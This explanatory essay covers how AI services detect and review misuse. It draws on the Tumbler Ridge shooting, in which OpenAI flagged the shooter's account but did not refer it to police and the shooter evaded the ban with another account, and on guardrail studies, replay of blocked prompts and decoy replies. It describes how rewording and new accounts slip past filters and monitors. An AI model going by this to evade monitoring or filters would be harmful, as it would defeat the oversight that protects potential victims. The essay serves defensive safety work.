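1. Stop the deletion of records. Pause automatic deletion for the user before closing the account, and ask the host and the developer in writing to keep their copies. Start with whatever expires soonest, since some text lasts only 30 days.
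2. Join the records. Put the operator's request ID, the gateway's correlation ID and the developer's response ID in one row for each attempt. Where an ID is missing, match by time and length, and mark the match as probable. Then look for other accounts that the same person used.
3. Build a timeline. Give each event two times: when it happened, and when someone at the company learned of it. Include changes to filters, models and logging settings.
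4. Establish what the user received, using delivery records as well as verdicts. The refusal of the fifth bank request doesn't show what happened to the next three.
5. Find out who saw the flags. For each alert, record who received it, when they opened it, what they decided and which rule they applied.

Preserving the records has to come first because a delay can make every later step impossible. It's better to interview staff after building the timeline, because they can then comment on particular alerts instead of relying on memory.

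The last step also determines the remedy. If nobody opened an alert, the operator may need more reviewers or fewer false positives. If someone read it and decided to do nothing, more logging won't help.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother and half-brother, five students and an educator, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*.

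Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the shooter's account in June 2025 and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral.

#### Applying the review steps

Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. An operator that deleted all text after 30 days would have had no conversations left to review. OpenAI still had enough information to contact the RCMP after the attack. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a police spokesman saying that investigators were also examining electronic devices and online activity. Reviewers should consider these sources too, because a user's computer or phone may hold text that the provider has deleted.

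OpenAI's systems failed to link the attacker's accounts. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she got past systems meant to stop banned users from returning. OpenAI found the second account only after the police announced her name, and then shared it with them. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, refers to "various accounts", so a reviewer should confirm the number from OpenAI's records instead of assuming there were two.

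A timeline that records both when each event happened and when OpenAI learned of it shows how the two accounts differed. OpenAI knew about the first account while the attacker was still using it, but learned about the second too late to act. The ban ended her use of the first account, which staff had examined, but she could continue on the second, which they hadn't connected to her.

It is harder to establish what ChatGPT gave her. CIPPIC reports that automated moderation flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* quotes an OpenAI statement that credits the detection to "automated tools and human investigations". That wording doesn't identify a refusal or the layer where one occurred, so ChatGPT may have refused some requests, answered them all, or given partial answers.

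Outsiders have had trouble getting OpenAI's records related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

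#### Who saw the flag

*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the flagged activity. Some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

OpenAI says it considered a referral and applied its rule. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which also summarises the Journal's reporting, gives the threshold as an "imminent and credible risk". A person can describe violence in detail without giving a date, a target or a plan, and OpenAI judged that these conversations did not meet the threshold.

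OpenAI's critics think it had enough warning. Edelson presents the decision as a choice by people who had the relevant information, not a failure of detection. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California and that the province's premier, David Eby, has accused the company of walking away from mediation with the victims' side.

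A high threshold for referring users to the police is defensible because many people who write about violence are novelists, gamers or people in distress, and a police visit can harm someone who never intended to hurt anyone. If real attackers are rare among flagged users, most referrals would be false alarms.

But that argument applies to everyone the software flags. OpenAI's staff had already narrowed the question to one account, and some of them thought it serious enough to report to the police. The risk could be far higher among the much smaller group of accounts that staff discuss, and estimating it would require knowing how similar cases they had discussed turned out.

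Knowing about the shooting makes the conversations look more alarming than they may have looked in June 2025. A fair review would compare what the staff had read with the threshold at the time, and separately assess whether that threshold was sensible. Without seeing the conversations, the public can't determine whether OpenAI applied its rule correctly. The province's coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

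#### Recording the decision

More detailed refusal logs probably wouldn't have changed the decision in June, because the signal had already reached people with the power to act. A record of their reasoning could still help the next reviewer. For any case where staff consider a referral to the police, an operator should keep:

- The text that the reviewers read, and anything they asked for but couldn't get.
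- The referral rule in force that day.
- Each reviewer's recommendation, including those who disagreed.
- The person who made the final decision, and the reason.
- The events that would reopen the case, such as a new account or a named target.

The last item is easy to leave out when a ban seems to have ended the matter. A reopening rule would also have required OpenAI to link the two accounts. If it had done so before the shooting, its staff could have read the new conversations alongside the old ones and reconsidered whether to call the police.

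## Testing whether early blocking hides misuse

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the flagged conversations reached staff who could read them. A request that a gateway filter blocks may never reach anyone who investigates misuse, which is the basis for the claim that early blocking deprives oversight of the signals it needs. That claim combines four possible losses:

| Possible loss | Cause | Can anyone recover it later? |
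|---|---|---|
| The request's text | Nobody saved it | No |
| The link to an account | Nobody attached an identifier | Sometimes, by matching times and network addresses |
| The answer the model would have given | The model never received the request | Partly, by running the saved request through the model offline |
| What the user would have done after getting an answer | The user got a refusal | No |

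The first two losses come from logging choices. A filter has to read a request to block it, so whoever runs the filter could also save the text and the user's ID. The developer depends on the operator to share what its gateway blocks.

The third and fourth losses are unavoidable at the time of an early block. The fourth also occurs when the model itself declines to write the bank message, because nobody learns what the user would have done with a finished one.

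### Selective labels in bail and lending

Statisticians have studied the last two losses in other fields as the "selective labels" problem, which arises when people can observe an outcome only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. Testing a prediction program on released defendants therefore means testing it on people whom judges already considered fairly safe.

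Lenders face the same problem, because they never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain that a scoring model looks better than it is when a lender tests it only on accepted applicants. They used a rare set of loans that a lender had approved at random to check "reject inference", the practice of guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved. Reject inference improved the scoring models only modestly. Correcting how lenders evaluate the models was more promising.

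In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes a lender comparing a new program's loan decisions with those of a human officer. When the program rejected a loan that the officer had approved, the lender could look up whether the borrower repaid, but there was no repayment record for loans that the officer had rejected and the program approved. Similarly, an operator deciding whether to change a filter can read the answers that a stricter filter would have stopped, but has no answers to read for the requests that only a looser filter would have let through.

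*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests that if experts always predict the same outcome for a certain kind of case, a program can learn from that prediction in place of the missing outcome. This is risky with an automated filter, which can be consistently wrong. A filter that blocks every question containing the word "suicide" is consistent whether or not the questions are harmful.

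A lender can see a default in its own accounts, but the operator of an AI service may never notice that its model has written a phishing message. Even when the model answers a request, someone usually has to read the answer to know the outcome.

### The Jev guardrail study

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) provide unusually good data on the third loss because they generated an answer to every prompt, including those their filter would block. The filter was Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question the developer specifies. It screened prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and blocked any with a harmfulness score of 0.5 or more.

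They used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe ones. The harmful prompts came from two public collections, 520 from AdvBench and 200 from XSTest. The safe prompts also came from XSTest, which chooses them because they sound dangerous. Without the filter, the model answered 527 of the harmful prompts and refused three of the safe ones. With it, users would have received 17 answers to harmful prompts and 27 refusals of safe ones:

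| | Harmful prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 720 | 250 |
| Blocked by the filter | 698 | 24 |
| Reached the model | 22 | 226 |
| Refused by the model | 5 | 3 |
| Answered | 17 | 223 |
| Blocked, but the model would have answered | 510 | 24 |

An operator with only the filtered logs would have every row except the last, if someone had labelled the prompts. The operator could calculate that users received answers to 17 of 720 harmful prompts, or 2.4%. That figure describes the whole service and would be misleading as a measure of the model, which answers 73% of the same prompts when the filter is off.

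Dividing by the 22 prompts that reached the model gives 77%, which is close to 73% partly by luck. The filter let through a very different mix of prompts, with 19 of the 22 coming from XSTest. For the XSTest prompts alone, the answer rate estimated from the logs is 79%, while the true rate is 89%. Even if the 22 had been a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 90%.

Without assumptions about the blocked prompts, the logs can only give a range. If *a* is the number of answers observed, *b* the number of blocked prompts and *N* the total, the model's true answer rate lies between:

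*a* / *N* and (*a* + *b*) / *N*

For the Jev study, the range is 2.4% to 99.3%. Its width equals the share of prompts that the filter blocked, so a filter that blocks nearly everything harmful leaves almost no evidence about the model behind it. The range is much narrower in *BioDisclose*, where OpenAI's filters blocked only about a fifth of the prompts. Zhu and colleagues chose not to guess where in that range the model would fall.

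The figure of 510 is probably too high as a count of harmful answers. Cognetti and Krishnamachari identified refusals by looking for 14 phrases and counted almost everything else as an answer. One of them read 40 randomly chosen answers to harmful prompts and found that 34 were harmful. If that share holds for the blocked prompts, the model would have given harmful answers to about 430 of them.

The study also can't measure the other three losses, because its prompts came from benchmarks, which have no accounts to link and no users to react.

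### The case against the claim

The request itself contains much of what an investigator needs. The bank user's five refused requests contain the same goal and the same false pretexts whichever layer refuses them. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, blocked text was enough to start the investigation.

Getting the missing answers would also require the service to provide harmful material. It can't find out what the bank user does with a convincing phishing message without supplying one. No amount of evidence about a user would justify providing help with a biological weapon.

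A refusal also does not always stop a service from collecting evidence of misuse. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but the user later returned for help polishing a status report that appeared to describe the campaign in progress. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the report included hashtags that OpenAI's researchers traced to posts on social media. OpenAI therefore learned a lot about the operation even though its model had refused to help plan it.

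This case is a limited argument for early blocking, because the model refused the first request and OpenAI could connect it with the second. If an operator's gateway had blocked the first request and kept no record, OpenAI would have seen only the report.

A block is also limited evidence of intent, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests were harmful and Jev performed as it did in the study, only about 9% of the requests it blocked would be misuse. The actual share should be higher, because ordinary safe requests sound much less dangerous than those in XSTest, but an investigator would still need the text of the blocked requests to tell which were harmful.

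### The case for the claim

People who get a refusal may leave, and the service then can't record their later requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that its investigators focus on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions", and a user who leaves after one block gives them no pattern to find. In the Takaichi case, OpenAI thinks the campaign probably went ahead on Chinese models that the operators hosted themselves, so no AI company would have a log of those requests.

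However, leaving after a refusal isn't a sign of bad intent. In interviews about refusals in mental health conversations, *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) found that some people came to accept the refusal and others stopped using the system, including one who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini.

It is also unclear whether early blocks drive away more users than later refusals do. Kireyev studied only refusals by models. On one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. A gateway block often returns a short, fixed message, so it might drive away more users than a longer refusal from the model would. But the short and long refusals may have followed different kinds of prompt, and a gateway can return a long message too.

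The effect also depends on who is asking. With the same version of GPT-4o, follow-up messages fell by 7.6 points per refusal in general traffic but by only 2.9 points in a sample selected for risky prompts, so an operator can't assume either number applies to its own users.

People who stay may adapt, which makes the remaining evidence harder to interpret. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies in theory what happens when a model's decisions change how people behave and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts. Suppose the writing assistant's gateway blocks requests for bank notices, and fraudsters learn to ask for "customer updates" instead. Blocks would fall and misuse would appear to have dropped, although the amount of fraud hadn't changed.

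The argument I find most persuasive concerns the later layers, because the Jev study supports it directly.

Only 22 of the 720 harmful prompts tested the model's own training. A weakness in that training could go unnoticed for months and then matter when the gateway times out, someone changes a threshold, or an attacker finds a wording that passes. Zhu and colleagues similarly say that external filtering doesn't remove the need for models that can resist reworded requests.

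Early blocking can also damage the next filter. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes this happening at Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses. Stripe trained a fraud model and began blocking the payments it scored as risky. A model that Stripe trained the same way a year later performed much worse, mainly because the first model had removed most of the obvious fraud from the data. Fraudsters had also changed their behaviour somewhat. The abstract of a Stripe talk at PyData says that new models would "forget" how to detect obvious fraud. An operator who trained a new filter only on requests that had been answered could make the same mistake.

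### Comparing the remedies

An operator or provider can recover some of the lost evidence in six ways:

| Remedy | Evidence gained | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log before blocking | The text, account and time of every blocked request | Storage and access controls | A collection of sensitive text |
| Flag without blocking, for low-harm categories | Real answers and real next moves | Little, beyond the logging | Some users receive answers that break the rules |
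| Replay | The answers the model would have given, and how the output filter would have judged them | Computing and human review | Staff have to store and read harmful answers |
| Random audit of unflagged traffic | An estimate of how much misuse the filters miss | Many readings for each case found | Staff read innocent users' text |
| Fallback to a weaker model | A real reply and the user's next move | A second model call | The weaker model may still help |
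| Decoy replies | More messages from a suspected abuser | Extra model calls and careful design | Innocent users receive misleading answers |

Logging should come first because it is cheap and replay is impossible without it. It also deals with the two losses that are avoidable.

Flagging without blocking is the only one of the six that shows what users do after a full answer from the usual model. Stripe uses a version of it. In Manapat's simplest example, Stripe allows a random 5% of the payments it would normally block, then waits to see which ones the cardholders dispute. If 100,000 payments score above the blocking threshold, Stripe allows 5,000. Each allowed payment represents 20 in the whole group, so if 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, the estimate for the group is 80,000.

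Stripe can measure the cost of each mistake in dollars, and Manapat imagines a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately allows. An AI service can't treat phishing kits this way, because the victims are strangers who never agreed to the experiment. The method suits categories where a wrong answer does little damage, such as mild insults or exaggerated advertising copy.

In the Jev study's second set-up, prompts with middling scores went to the model, and Jev checked the answers before release. The number of harmful prompts reaching the model rose from 22 to 59, and refusals of safe prompts fell from 27 to 10. But users would have received 40 answers to harmful prompts instead of 17. The replay produced evidence on all 720 prompts without giving anyone an answer.

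### Replaying blocked requests

A replay works like this:

1. Save each blocked request in full, with the earlier turns, the operator's instructions and the model version.
2. Choose a random sample and record each request's chance of selection.
3. Run the sample through the model in a closed environment. Replace any tools with simulations, so that an agent can't send a real email.
4. Run the answers through the output filter and save its verdicts.
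5. Have people or a judge model decide which answers are harmful, then scale the result up to all the blocked requests.

Suppose an input classifier blocks 10,000 requests in a month. The provider replays 400 of them, and 60 produce harmful answers. The share is 60/400, or 15%, so the model would have given harmful answers to about 1,500 of the 10,000. The standard error of the share is:

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.018

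Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 1,150 to 1,850 requests.

The interval assumes that the requests are independent, which they often aren't. If a few accounts sent most of the 10,000, the sample contains less information than 10,000 independent requests would. In one of Kireyev's data sets, allowing for repeat users made the standard error more than six times as large. If it only doubled here, the interval would widen to about 800 to 2,200. The provider should calculate the standard error by account and report how many accounts received the harmful answers.

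Judging errors can change the estimate. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) found that judge models often label weak or even nonsensical answers as harmful, despite instructions to consider real-world harm. If people read the 60 answers the judge labeled harmful and find only 51 harmful, the estimate falls to 1,275. They should also read some of the other 340, since a judge can miss harmful answers too.

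Testers may need to run each request several times. A model that answers a request one time in ten will usually refuse it in a single replay, but a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

The output filter's verdicts are as valuable as the answers. A filter that would have stopped 57 of the 60 harmful answers is a good backup for the input classifier. If it would have stopped only 20, the provider is relying heavily on the classifier and should know that before the classifier fails.

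A replay can also find false positives. Jev gave the question "What is suicide?" a score of 0.59, enough to block it, but gave the model's answer only 0.03. A reviewer who saw both scores would have good reason to suspect the block was a mistake.

Operators can replay requests that their own gateway blocked, but they can't switch off the provider's classifiers. If they send hundreds of blocked requests to the provider, its monitoring may treat the test as an attack, so they should agree on the test with the provider first or ask the provider to run it.

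#### What a replay leaves out

D'Amour distinguishes systems that can decide past cases again from people, who can't. A provider can give the third bank request to the model months later and see what it would have written, but nobody can find out what the user would have typed next.

An operator can, however, test whether the layer that refuses a request affects what users do. It could select users whose requests the gateway would block and, according to a replay, the model would also refuse. The gateway would block such requests as usual for a random half of these users and pass them to the model for the other half. The model would decline in its own words, with the output filter on in case it complied. The operator could then compare how many users in each group rewrote the request, left, or returned under another account.

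The experiment would need nearly 400 users in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% of users continuing. It would directly test the part of the claim with the least evidence behind it, and would risk releasing few harmful answers.

### Auditing traffic that no filter flagged

Replay covers only the requests that a filter caught. To estimate what the filters miss, reviewers have to read a random sample of the rest, which is slow when misuse is rare. If they read 1,000 unflagged requests and find no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 3,000 cases per million requests.

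Sampling more heavily just below the filter's threshold helps. Manapat recommends a similar approach above the threshold, where Stripe allows a larger share of borderline payments than of obvious frauds. With either approach, the analyst weights each sampled item by one divided by its chance of selection, so a harmful request that had a 1% chance counts as 100 requests. Someone still needs to read some of the low-scoring requests, because the bank user's polite customer notice would be among them.

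An audit should include the surrounding conversation, or its readers would mark that notice harmless.

### Decoy replies

A service can also give a suspected abuser a useless answer that looks like progress. Security teams have long done this with honeypots, fake systems that attract attackers so that defenders can watch them. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) argues that one refusal isn't enough to reveal what a user wants. Its system offers suspicious but harmless bait over several turns and tracks how closely the user follows it, how much detail they ask for, and whether their wording becomes evasive.

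*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses four AI agents. One delays the attacker with ambiguous replies, one gives advice that sounds helpful but can't be used, one studies the logs for patterns, and one coordinates the others. The paper reports that this system cut the success rate of attacks by an average of 69% compared with other defences and increased the resources attackers used by 149%. The main data set contains only 100 attack conversations of three to ten turns, and the models tested include GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old. The results don't show how long a real fraudster would keep following vague advice before trying another service.

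If the bank user received a decoy, the operator might learn which bank the user had in mind and where the stolen passwords would go. But a fraud trainer who triggered the same system would get bad material for a class and might not notice. After an ordinary refusal, the trainer would at least know to look elsewhere. Decoys can also distort the evidence, because a curious person may accept a suggestion they would never have thought of, and the log would then make them look more determined than they were.

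For these reasons, an operator should probably limit decoys to accounts that a person has already reviewed and mark every decoy in the log. Without that mark, a later reviewer could mistake a decoy for real help with a fraud.
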